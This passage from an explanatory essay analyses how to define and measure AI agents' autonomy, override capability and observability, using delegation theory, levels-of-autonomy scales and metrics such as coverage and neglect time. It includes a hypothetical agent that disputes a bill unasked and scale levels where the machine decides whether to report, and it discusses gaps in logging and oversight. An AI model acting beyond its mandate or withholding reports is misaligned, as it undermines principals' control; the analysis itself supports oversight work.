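# Measuring autonomy, override and observability in AI systems that act for people

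## What is delegated to an AI agent, and what there is to measure

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages, changing records or making payments. People and firms give agents tasks with many steps, which the agents carry out with little or no help. The person or organisation an agent does the task for is its principal. These arrangements vary in three respects. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent, as deployed, decides and acts without its principal's involvement. Override capability is the degree to which the principal can stop, redirect or reverse the agent's actions in time. Observability is the degree to which the principal can work out the agent's internal state from what they can see. Whether these can be measured depends first on what a principal gives up by delegating a task.

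### Delegation and discretion

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argued that the notion of a software agent rests on doing a task on someone's behalf, so explaining agents and their autonomy requires an account of delegation. Under the definition they gave a year later in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. They write this as Delegates(A B x), where the task x = (α, g) pairs an action α with the result g it should bring about. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, possibly without knowing which.

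In its basic form, the definition concerns only what A believes and wants: A wants the result, believes that B can and will produce it in time, prefers to get it through B, and does not intend to produce it herself. B need not know about any of this, and Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for a B with no beliefs or intentions at all. We can therefore say that a firm has delegated its bookkeeping to a language model without first settling whether the model has intentions. Their stricter form, a contract, does require B to know of the request and commit itself. Castelfranchi's later *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* contrasts the broad, basic notion with the one usual in organisations, where A also empowers B and passes on resources and some responsibility. The broad notion leaves out too much for an AI agent that pays invoices, because that agent needs access to a bank account.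 For AI agents, it is more useful to define delegation as handing a task to another party together with some authority to decide how to do it.

How much authority an agent receives depends on how much the principal leaves open. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call close delegation, the principal fully specifies the task and the agent only executes it, as in "Pay invoice 1182 today, 400 euros, from the current account." In open delegation, such as "Get the supplier accounts straight by Friday," the principal also delegates the search for a plan, its execution and sometimes the choice between alternatives. In their terms, an agent has discretion over a task when the principal has delegated some decision about it.

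A careful principal mostly cannot avoid this by specifying everything. She delegates openly in part because she does not know enough about the world to specify every detail. On Monday, for example, she cannot know which of Thursday's invoices will have the wrong amount. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that delegating an action to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt what it is doing.

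When an agent has discretion, the principal needs to know what it is doing and be able to intervene. If the task is fully specified, the principal knows beforehand what the agent will do and only has to check that it happened. If the task is open, she may never learn which plan the agent chose. The principal, the agent itself or a third party can do the checking, or it may not be done at all. Falcone and Castelfranchi count the agent as more autonomous the less specified the task is, the more decisions the principal delegates, and the more of the checking she gives up or passes to the agent.

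An agent can cause problems without being disloyal. Suppose it finds that a supplier has billed twice and, without being asked, writes to dispute the second bill, a day after the owner settled the matter by phone. The agent may have meant to help, but it caused trouble because it changed one part of a plan without knowing the rest. Falcone and Castelfranchi see a trade-off: the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to do something the principal didn't expect.

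Economists reach a similar conclusion by starting from diverging interests. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, reviews the classic results. Jensen and Meckling's agency theory holds that delegation saves the principal's attention but creates risk where objectives diverge and the agent's behaviour is costly to monitor. Aghion and Tirole separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. Suppose an owner signs a payment list that the agent drew up from records only the agent has read. She has formal authority over the payments, but how much real authority she has is much less clear, and counting her signatures does not measure it.

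### The parts of an agent

A present-day agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, called the harness. The model takes in text and produces text, including requests to use tools. The harness supplies the tools, permissions and memory, and runs the loop in which the model works. In one turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task and the relevant history, and the model returns a request, such as to open a file. The harness checks the request against the permission settings, carries it out or refuses it, and passes the result back to the model. Each such action is a tool call, the smallest unit that a log usually records. The trace is a fuller record of the run that includes the tool calls, their results, the agent's messages and any reasoning it shows.

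Autonomy therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. The same model may have equal capability, meaning what it can achieve when allowed to try, in a harness that requires the principal's approval before every call and in one that never does, but it has much more autonomy in the second.

Permission settings determine much of that difference. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort an agent's possible actions into three tiers and illustrate them with a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The system may read a patient's chart on its own, it may draft discharge instructions that then wait for a clinician, and it may never sign a discharge order, whatever anyone instructs. They also want the principal to set stop conditions in advance, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, and say that omitting them is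 a common source of runaway behaviour.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), approval at the moment of action suits high-consequence steps, but it works only as well as the summary the approver reads. The same paper treats delegation as a continuing property of a workflow, in which the agent has to obtain, preserve and narrow its authority as the work unfolds, and leave evidence of it. Measuring delegation therefore requires examining the run itself as well as its initial settings.

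Session memory holds the material of the current task and lasts only until the task ends, while durable memory carries over to later tasks. In the hospital example, the harness deletes the patient's notes when the episode closes and keeps only anonymised patterns. An agent with durable memory may act today on something it stored last month that does not appear in today's log.

Finally, an agent can start other agents to do part of its task. The hospital system has a coordinating agent with three subagents: one for medication, one for insurance and scheduling, and one for the discharge instructions. The design of the harness determines whether a subagent's calls reach the log that the principal reads.

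### One hundred tool calls

In a hypothetical example, a small firm has an agent reconcile its supplier invoices. The agent compares them with orders and bank statements, corrects the ledger and pays what the firm owes. One run takes 100 tool calls. The owner has set the harness to ask her only before payments. A subagent does some of the reading, and its calls do not appear in the log.

| Tool calls | Number | Needs the owner's approval | Can she undo it? | In the log |
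|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by the main agent | 35 | no | nothing to undo | yes |
| Reads by the subagent | 25 | no | nothing to undo | no |
| Ledger edits | 30 | no | yes | yes |
| Payments | 10 | yes | no | yes |

The owner takes no part in 90 of the 100 calls, which is some indication of the agent's autonomy. Her power to override depends on the type of call. She can reverse a wrong ledger edit if she notices it, but she cannot reverse a wrong payment and can prevent it only when the harness prompts her. Observability is limited because the log holds only 75 of the calls, and even a complete log would show the agent's actions but not its internal state. If the agent has wrongly concluded that two suppliers are the same company, the owner has to infer this from the odd edits that result.

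These are separate matters. A harness could show her every call live and give her no way to stop one.

### From a notion to a number

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines measurement, in the broadest sense, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. The difficulty lies in the rules. Nobody can directly measure how far an agent decides without its principal, but a log records calls and approvals. Measuring autonomy therefore requires a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest. In the invoice run, an obvious proxy is the share of calls that went ahead without approval, which was 90%.

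A measure is valid if it measures what it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports a strict criterion from Denny Borsboom, who writes on psychological measurement, under which a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcome. The 90% figure does badly by this standard in two ways. If a new version of the harness needs two calls to read a document where the old one needed one, the run has 160 calls, 150 of them without approval, and the figure rises to 94% although the owner does exactly what she did before. If the owner gets tired and approves payments without reading them, the agent in effect decides the payments too, but the figure stays at 90%.

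The same run can give other misleading figures. Leaving out the reads, on the ground that they change nothing, gives 30 of 40, or 75%. Using only the log gives 65 of 75, or 87%. Each of these counts is correct and repeatable, but that doesn't establish what it measures. Psychologists face this problem with questionnaires and address it through construct validation, which tests whether different procedures meant to measure the same attribute give consistent results. For autonomy, one might compare the share of unapproved calls, the time an agent works between interventions, and the sum of money it can move alone. If all three rank a set of agents in the same order, that is some evidence that they measure a common attribute. If they don't, one of the measures may be bad, or autonomy may have several sides. In that respect it may be like poverty and the quality of PhD programmes, which the encyclopedia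 discusses. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt hold that such concepts have too many sides for a single metric and need several measures, or a matrix of them.

A valid number still leaves open how much arithmetic it will bear. Stevens distinguished four types of scale, of which two matter most here. An ordinal scale gives ranks only. The standard example is the Mohs scale, which orders minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. A mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4, but not twice as hard, and any renumbering that keeps the order would do as well. A ratio scale has a meaningful zero, so multiples mean something: ten payments are twice five, and zero payments are none at all. Counting is the foremost ratio scale, on Stevens's account. (A meaningful zero is not automatic, even for respectable physical scales. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30.)

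The difference matters to anyone who averages ratings. Suppose an assessor grades autonomy from 1 to 4, and agent P scores 1 on one task and 4 on another while agent Q scores 3 on both. Q has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If the top grade is relabelled 10, which an ordinal scale permits, P leads by 5.5 to 3, although the agents have not changed. Stevens did not want to ban such averages, because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they err to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal. Statisticians have objected to his whole scheme of scale types. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, by Velleman and Wilkinson, criticises its use to guide the design of statistical software. An assessor can grade autonomy without settling that dispute, and can still ask, as Stevens did of any scale, which changes to the numbers would lose no information.

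The same property can also be measured on different types of scale, depending on the procedure. The scratch test measures hardness on an ordinal scale, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that other methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, measure it on a ratio scale. So the current practice of grading autonomy in ranks does not prove that ranks are the best possible scale. A count of tool calls is on a ratio scale, but that does not make it a ratio-scale measure of autonomy.

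### Who needs the numbers

The information a scale must provide depends on the decision it is used for. The owner of the firm, as a user, wants to know whether to hand over the invoices at all and which calls should require approval. If she is only choosing between two products, a ranking may be enough.

Arora and colleagues ask developers to justify using an agent by a threshold fixed beforehand, such as a cut of at least 20% in discharge delays over 90 patient episodes, and a percentage cut makes sense only on a ratio scale. They also want developers to re-test the boundaries between permission tiers whenever the underlying model changes, so the measure has to mean the same thing before and after the change. A regulator who wants to limit what agents may do without approval needs a measure that works across companies' products and that a developer cannot improve by splitting one call into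 two. To check other people's claims, auditors need the log, including the part that subagents produce.

Outsiders currently have little information with which to assess AI agents. Arora and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found no published internal safety evaluations for 25 of 30 deployed agents and no third-party testing for 23. They caution that a developer may have run tests it did not publish.

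## Levels of autonomy and what they mix together

Engineers have mostly graded autonomy in levels. The oldest scale still in wide use comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how a person can operate the arms and sensors of a remote undersea vehicle with varying amounts of help from a computer. At the time, people tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter that idea. Most later scales, including those for AI agents, also put the person in charge at the lowest level and the machine in charge at the highest. Such a scale measures autonomy only if autonomy is what increases from one level to the next.

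### Ten ways to share a decision

The 1978 list describes ten ways in which a person and a computer can share a single decision.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's say | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | decides | knows already |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | decides | knows already |
| 3 | Suggests one option | decides | knows already |
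| 4 | Selects an action for the person to take or leave | decides | knows already |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | must approve | hears beforehand |
| 6 | Selects an action and carries it out unless stopped | has plenty of time to stop it | hears beforehand |
| 7 | Does the whole job | none | always hears afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job | none | hears only on asking |
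| 9 | Does the whole job | none | hears if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and does it | none | hears if the computer so decides |

From level 1 to level 5 the computer takes over more of the choosing, and at level 5 it also acts once the person agrees. At level 6 it no longer needs agreement, so the person has to object to stop the action. This raises the computer's autonomy, but it also makes the person's power to override depend on how quickly they notice and react.

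At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer does the same job, equally free from interference, and only the reporting changes. At level 9 the computer also decides whether to report, but that isn't a decision about the job. The three levels therefore differ in observability, and a scale that measured only autonomy would treat them as one level.

The wording of the list has also changed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the person a restricted time to veto at level 6, whereas the 1978 version gave them plenty. A system described as "level 6" may therefore allow a person a day to object or only two seconds.

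The larger change in 2000 was to divide a task into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent might collect and compare bank statements by itself and suggest which bills to pay, but not pay any. An assessor can record these differences as four levels instead of having to choose one number from the old list. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to decide which functions to automate, and how far, by looking at the effects on people, such as workload and awareness of the situation. But each level can still mix how much of the work the computer does with whether the person can veto it and what the person is told.

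A paper from the STS Roundtable, a network concerned with the joint design of work and technology, argues that these refinements still imply that full automation is the goal. It also argues that a single axis can represent only cases where more automation brings less human control.

### From cars to software agents

The best-known scale of this kind is J3016, a standard for driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the human watches the road. A level 3 car does all the driving under stated conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals. A level 4 car also handles problems without a person's help, but still only under stated conditions, such as within one mapped city. A level 5 car does the same without being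 limited to stated conditions.

Four things change as the level rises on this scale: how many control tasks the car performs, who watches the road, who deals with failures, and the conditions in which the car can drive. Only the last of these changes between levels 4 and 5. Within the city where it operates, a level 4 taxi needs no more help from its passenger than a level 5 car would, so the step from 4 to 5 is an increase in capability. SAE advises against using the word "autonomous", and it assigns the level to the driving feature in use rather than to the car.

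*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the vehicle levels to artificial agents in general. At level 4, a warehouse robot manages inventory continuously inside a fenced facility, and supervisors can override or redirect it. At level 5, a digital agronomist plans planting, irrigation and harvests in all conditions and needs no human oversight. Both the range of conditions and the provision for override change between levels 4 and 5.

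Even simple software can be hard to place on her scale, as level 1 shows. Her example is a grammar tool that changes nothing unless the user approves, but she later also puts checkers that autocorrect without asking at level 1. The user can reject a correction in both cases, before the text changes in the first and afterwards in the second. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the scale is meant to grade what the software does unasked or what the user can prevent.

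### One request, five roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing the model, tools or environment. To show this, they describe a user asking the same agent, at every level, how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user.

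At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research and the agent assists as she works. It suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a report she is reading if she requests it, and offers completions when she opens a code editor. It carries out only what she has asked for or approved.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. She edits a plan the agent drafted, and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while she keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. It tells her when it reaches a paywall, and she decides to skip the article. If it keeps repeating the same steps or invents references, she can take over its work at any point.

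At level 3 she becomes a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks her which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with her. She can ask it to delay the data analysis until she has seen the research questions, and it revises its plan. She can also pause it and ask it to redo steps.

At level 4, the user is an approver who specifies beforehand which actions need her consent, such as anything behind a login screen. The agent shows her its plan for information only and chooses the datasets itself. It checks with her when it needs a password, or to confirm that the report should be a casual document in bullet points. A level 3 agent might instead have asked her what she wanted from the report.

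At level 5 she is an observer. The agent finds ways around obstacles and delivers a finished report with analysis and figures. She can read its activity log, but her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

The example supports Feng and colleagues' main claim, since the agent could have done the whole job alone at every level. It also shows that a second quantity, the user's ability to override the agent, changes between levels. At level 2 the user can take control and edit the agent's work freely, but at level 3 she may only be able to request changes. This loss doesn't follow from the agent's greater initiative, because a developer could build an agent that consults nobody and still lets the user take over at any moment. Mirsky's warehouse robot is close to that. It fits none of the five roles, because its supervisors may never hear from it, as at level 5, but they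 can redirect it, which a level 5 observer cannot do.

### Capability, agency and permission

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. (They use "intention" loosely enough to cover software.) An agent that can call a calculator but cannot browse the web has little agency, because it can do little. But if it runs all day in the background of an application, processing many calculations without supervision, it has a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but regularly asks its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent. The number of tools an agent has is therefore poor evidence of its autonomy.

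Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, make a similar distinction using different terms. One axis is automation, the machine's share of the task, and another is technical autonomy, its independence in how it performs that share. For example, two self-driving cars may both do all the driving, but one always responds to the same information in the same predefined way, while the other learns and changes its behaviour. Their term "automation" is closer to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy. Simmler and Frischknecht's autonomy axis also covers how well people can understand the machine's actions, so it includes an aspect of observability.

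In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose that organisations grade what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. Their capability levels run from C1, a model or tool that returns results when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. Their levels of allowed autonomy run from A1, where a person invokes each task, to A5, where people only set policies. A reviewer grades the capability first, then considers risk, reversibility and accountability and decides how much of that capability the organisation will let the agent use.

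Zheng and colleagues illustrate the scheme with two systems in use at ExxonMobil, where they work. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole repair (C4), but the company deploys it under supervision (A3) because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It can carry out tasks that people define (C3), but it only gives advice (A2) because a mistake in sizing equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is down a well.

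The scheme does not fully separate permission from capability, because it caps permission at the level of capability, so a C1 system gets at most A1. A reviewer who graded the calculator agent as C1 could not record that it runs all day with nobody invoking it. Yet Zheng and colleagues write elsewhere that a less capable system may receive greater freedom within a tightly limited scope, which seems right. Capability limits what an agent will do well, but it doesn't stop an owner from leaving a bad agent unattended.

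Permission also differs from autonomy as deployed, since an agent with permission to act alone may keep asking anyway.

### Autonomy as something an agent can do

A rival view is that autonomy is an ability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grades it by how much of a task a system can perform without a person. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) similarly defines it as a capacity to operate without external guidance, and includes it among five dimensions for comparing agents.

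This view is reasonable, because an agent that often needs help will involve its user a lot, whatever its designer intended. Ability also matters when assessing what an agent could do without its restrictions. Feng and colleagues give an example, although it works somewhat against their own emphasis. Suppose a safety test measures whether an agent can earn money by itself. A level 5 agent passes, but a level 4 agent fails because it stops for an approval. If one click from a user would let the level 4 agent earn the money, the two agents pose similar risks.

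An agent's ability is the same whether approvals are on or off, so a principal can't learn from it what the agent will do in her firm without asking her. "Capability" already means ability. If "autonomy" means ability too, there is no word left for the approval arrangement she has to choose.

Feng and colleagues run into this problem when they turn to measurement. They propose autonomy certificates, documents in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and its environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The independent body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, would test the claim privately before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed.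 Other developers could use the certificates when combining agents, for example to avoid building a system entirely from level 1 agents that all wait for someone to give them work.

They suggest checking a claimed level with an "assisted evaluation". Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, the evaluators add approvals, then consultation and so on until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level.

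Suppose a developer builds an agent to run unattended, and it completes 60% of its tasks. With a pass threshold of 50%, the agent is rated level 5. With a threshold of 80%, it fails alone, and if it passes only once a user takes over the difficult parts, it is rated level 2, even though its design is the same and nobody collaborates with it in deployment. The rating would be useful as advice on how much help to give the agent, but it depends too much on how good the agent is to be a measure of autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense.

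### Where each scale changes its subject

None of these scales measures one thing from bottom to top. The table shows the steps where something other than autonomy changes.

| Scale | Step | Does the machine do more without the person? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 to 6 | yes | approval becomes a veto (override) |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 to 9 | hardly | what the person hears (observability) |
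| SAE J3016 | 4 to 5 | not within the same conditions | where the car can drive (capability) |
| Mirsky | 4 to 5 | yes | range of conditions (capability) and provision for override |
| Feng and colleagues | 2 to 3 | yes | takeover and free editing may disappear (override) |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 to 5 | yes | all input except the off switch disappears (override) |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 to A4 | yes | actions may now be irreversible (override), and the scope widens |

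In practice, an agent's autonomy, people's ability to override it and their ability to observe it often change together, since people who stop supervising a machine also tend to see less of what it does. This makes a single scale convenient, but the scale is unreliable for the arrangements a careful principal would want, such as an agent that works alone, reports everything and stops at once when told to.

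### What level is the invoice agent?

An assessor who has to pick a level for the small firm's invoice agent must combine separate facts about approval, reversal and logging. The owner approves only its payments and can undo its ledger edits, and the log leaves out the subagent's reads.

| Action | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues, permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 5 | approver | A3, because she approves them |
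| Ledger edits | 8 | observer, except that she can change the work | A3, because she can undo them |
| Reads by the main agent | 8 | observer | A3, because there is nothing to undo |
| Reads by the subagent | 9 | observer, without the log | A3, because there is nothing to undo |

On the 1978 scale, the subagent's reads rank highest and the payments, which can cost the firm money, rank lowest. The reads are among the most harmless things the system does, and they get a 9 only because the log omits them. If the owner turns on logging for subagents, the reads drop to 8, although the subagent's behavior hasn't changed.

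Feng and colleagues grade each agent as a whole and would presumably put this one at level 4 because it seeks approval for consequential actions. That describes the payments fairly but leaves out that the owner can freely rewrite the ledger, which they list as a characteristic of level 2. The permission scale puts everything at A3, which covers both actions that a person approves and actions that a person can reverse. Approving an action before a mistake protects the owner very differently from reversing it afterwards.

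Averaging the levels would not help either, because they are ranks and the distance from 5 to 8 has no fixed size. SAE's approach to cars is better. It grades each function separately and gives the whole system no grade.

### The case against levels

Military advisers raised this difficulty before language-model agents existed. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, objected that a system performs many functions at once, some with a human closely involved and others without, so it can be at more than one level at the same time. The Board wanted the Department of Defense to stop debating definitions of levels. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, later told a defence-industry conference that the Board had instead recommended a framework with three facets: who at each rank of command controls what, how the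 division of work shifts during a mission, and what the designers trade off in the system as a whole.

The invoice agent example supports the Board's view of levels. The Board's definition of autonomy is less helpful, because it calls autonomy "a capability (or set of capabilities)" that makes an action automatic or self-governing within limits. This mixes autonomy with capability, which Zheng and colleagues carefully separate.

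*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) responds partly to the Board's report. Its seven myths include the beliefs that autonomy has only one dimension and that its levels are clearly separated. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine with more freedom than ability will make mistakes that nobody is there to catch, while one with more ability than freedom will spend its time waiting for people. These are the two cases a designer most needs to recognise, but a scale that raises ability and freedom together cannot represent either.

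They also argue that full autonomy, the highest level, does not exist, because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. A development plan that aims for that level is therefore aiming for something nobody can build. The last of the seven myths they reject is that full autonomy is always desirable.

Defenders of levels differ on what the levels are for. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes the criticism that the 1978 levels gave designers no guidance, and replies that Sheridan and Verplank never intended them to. Sheridan remarked in 2000, as quoted in the STS Roundtable paper, that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected." Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, goes further and claims that levels, combined with the four functions, can help in design. David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, had doubted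 this. Wickens answers him with a model of trade-offs in which routine performance tends to improve as the degree of automation rises, but people cope worse when the automation fails. He claims to address only some of Kaber's concerns.

An older experiment gives some support to each side. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people performed a simulated control task, sharing the work in various ways with a computer that sometimes failed. While the computer worked, they did best when it carried out the actions. After a failure, they recovered less well if it had been carrying out the actions for them. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. So the division of work does have measurable effects, as Wickens's argument requires. But the effects depended on which function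 the computer took over, and an intermediate arrangement could do worse than both extremes, which a designer could not have predicted from its rank.

The argument that levels help people communicate is easier to accept. Zheng and colleagues want lawyers and risk managers to be able to use their levels alongside engineers, and labels such as "eyes on" and "mind off" are easy to remember. Feng and colleagues want developers to state a design choice in a form that others can read. For this purpose, a level only needs to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it. That hasn't been shown yet, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much level assignments vary to future work. Until then, a plain description may work as well. The owner's accountant learns more from "I approve payments, I can undo ledger edits, and I don't see what the subagent reads" than from "level 4," and needs less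 explanation.

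## Autonomy as a number

The owner's description of her invoice agent shows her accountant who approves what, but not whether the agent has more autonomy this month than last or where a contract should cap that autonomy. Researchers have proposed several numerical measures that might show both. Some count the decisions an agent makes alone or time how long it can work unattended. Others estimate how much of the result comes from the person, or how much the agent's own past determines what it does next. Another calculates what level of autonomy would be cheapest.

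### Counting decisions

Coverage is the share of decisions that a system makes without a person:

coverage = decisions made without the person / all decisions

Coverage, the share of cases a model judges itself, comes from machine-learning research on learning to defer, where a model learns both to judge cases and to pass some of them to a human expert. A model that judges 800 of 1,000 scans and passes the other 200 to a radiologist has a coverage of 80%. Each scan is one decision of the same kind. Researchers also look at the error rate, because a model can raise its coverage by keeping difficult cases that it should have passed to the expert.

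An agent's tool calls vary much more than scans do. The invoice agent's coverage is 90% when every call counts equally, but 0% for the ten payments, its only irreversible actions, because the owner approves them all. The first figure alone would suggest that the agent is almost unsupervised, and the second that it needs approval for everything.

The owner is better off with the two separate figures, because combining them means choosing how much weight to give a payment, and the log provides no basis for that choice. If each payment has weight w and every other call has weight 1, coverage is 90 / (90 + 10w). That is 90% if a payment counts the same as a file read, 50% if it counts nine times as much, and 10% if it counts 81 times as much.

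Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, count tasks instead of calls, for agents that manage parts of a supply chain. They record when someone delegates a task to the agent, and when the agent consults someone for information, preferences or approval before continuing. Let N be the number of tasks in a run, N_I the number that the agent generated itself, and N_C the number that required a consultation. Then:

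initiative rate: IR = N_I / N

consultation rate: CR = N_C / N

autonomy score: AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are at least zero and add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The term 1 − CR is coverage again, measured over tasks. The initiative rate accounts for who thought of the work, which coverage leaves out. An agent that works through the owner's checklist and one that draws up its own can have the same coverage, but the second has more autonomy.

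Like a count of tool calls, this score depends on how finely the work is split, and here the agent itself does the splitting. If the owner gives the agent one task, and it creates 19 more and consults her on 10 of the 20, its score with equal weights is (0.95 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.73. If it creates 99 smaller tasks for the same job and asks the same ten questions, its score is (0.99 + 0.9) / 2, or about 0.95. Scores are therefore comparable only if the agents divide their work by the same rule and the assessors use the same weights. Trumpler and colleagues also define collaboration, in which a person and an agent work on a task together, but leave it out of the score, so an agent that works alongside a person all day without formally consulting her could score close to 1.

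Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another with delays. Language-model agents played all four companies for ten simulated weeks. In each run, one company's agent received one of five prompts based on Feng and colleagues' user roles, while the others kept the middle prompt. Over 240 runs, the scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83, with few at the low end. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. There was no statistically clear trend for the other two companies.

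This fits the paper's claim that autonomy differs from capability, since more autonomy did not reliably improve results. The evidence is weaker for the paper's suggestion that companies close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight. The "user" whom the agents consulted was a simple function that approved every request, so consulting it could not correct a bad order but still lowered the agent's score. A count of consultations includes every request the agent made, regardless of how useful the answer was.

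### How long it can be left alone

In human-robot interaction research, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* measures a robot's autonomy by how long its user can neglect it. Their simplest example is a robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The user can do other things until the robot stops.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formal definitions. Neglect time (NT) is the expected time for which a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time (IT) is the expected time the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. Two further quantities follow, if interaction time stands for the whole effort of dealing with the robot:

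attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

Attention demand is the fraction of the user's time that one robot takes up. Fan-out is the largest number of identical, independent robots that one person could manage. If the owner can leave her invoice agent for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes to attend to it, the agent demands 10% of her attention, and she could in principle run ten of them. In practice she would manage fewer, because she also needs time to work out what each agent has been doing.

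These figures reflect when an agent interrupts its owner, which coverage does not measure. An agent that saves its ten payments for the end of the run and one that interrupts the owner ten times during the morning both have 90% coverage, but only the first lets her do much other work.

Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure neglect time. One is to put the robot in a random place with a random goal and time how long it makes progress. The other is to watch real use and stop the clock when performance falls below the threshold or the user gives a new instruction. Real use gives more accurate figures, because users often notice that a robot is heading into a dead end before the robot detects a problem. But the result then depends on the user's trust as well as the robot's performance, because a user who distrusts the robot will intervene sooner.

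They point out that a developer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. If the invoice agent works at half speed and so reaches its next difficulty after 36 minutes instead of 18, its fan-out rises from 10 to 19, but each agent does half as much work in a given time.

The choice of threshold can matter even more. Crandall and colleagues draw the performance of a fully autonomous robot as a flat line, because neglect doesn't affect it, though the line is lower than a person could achieve by steering. If the threshold is just below that line, the robot's neglect time is infinite. Raising the threshold to just above the line reduces the neglect time to zero, because the robot never performs well enough, even though neither the robot nor the freedom its user gives it has changed.

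Minutes form a ratio scale, but comparing neglect times between tasks requires great care. The same robot needs more attention on ground with more obstacles, and Crandall and colleagues stress that their performance measures all depend on the task. Neglect time also increases when an agent becomes more skilful or when its owner removes an approval prompt, so a principal who sees only the minutes cannot tell whether capability or permission has changed.

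The measure fails when an agent goes wrong while appearing to make progress. Olsen and Goodrich's example is a robot that rapidly gets closer to its target while driving into a cul-de-sac. An invoice agent that has mistaken two suppliers for one may also keep matching bills at full speed. If the owner judges performance by bills matched per hour, she will overestimate the agent's neglect time until she reads the ledger.

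### The person's share of the outcome

A person can be present for every decision and affect none of them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much difference the person makes. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

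H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, once one knows Y.

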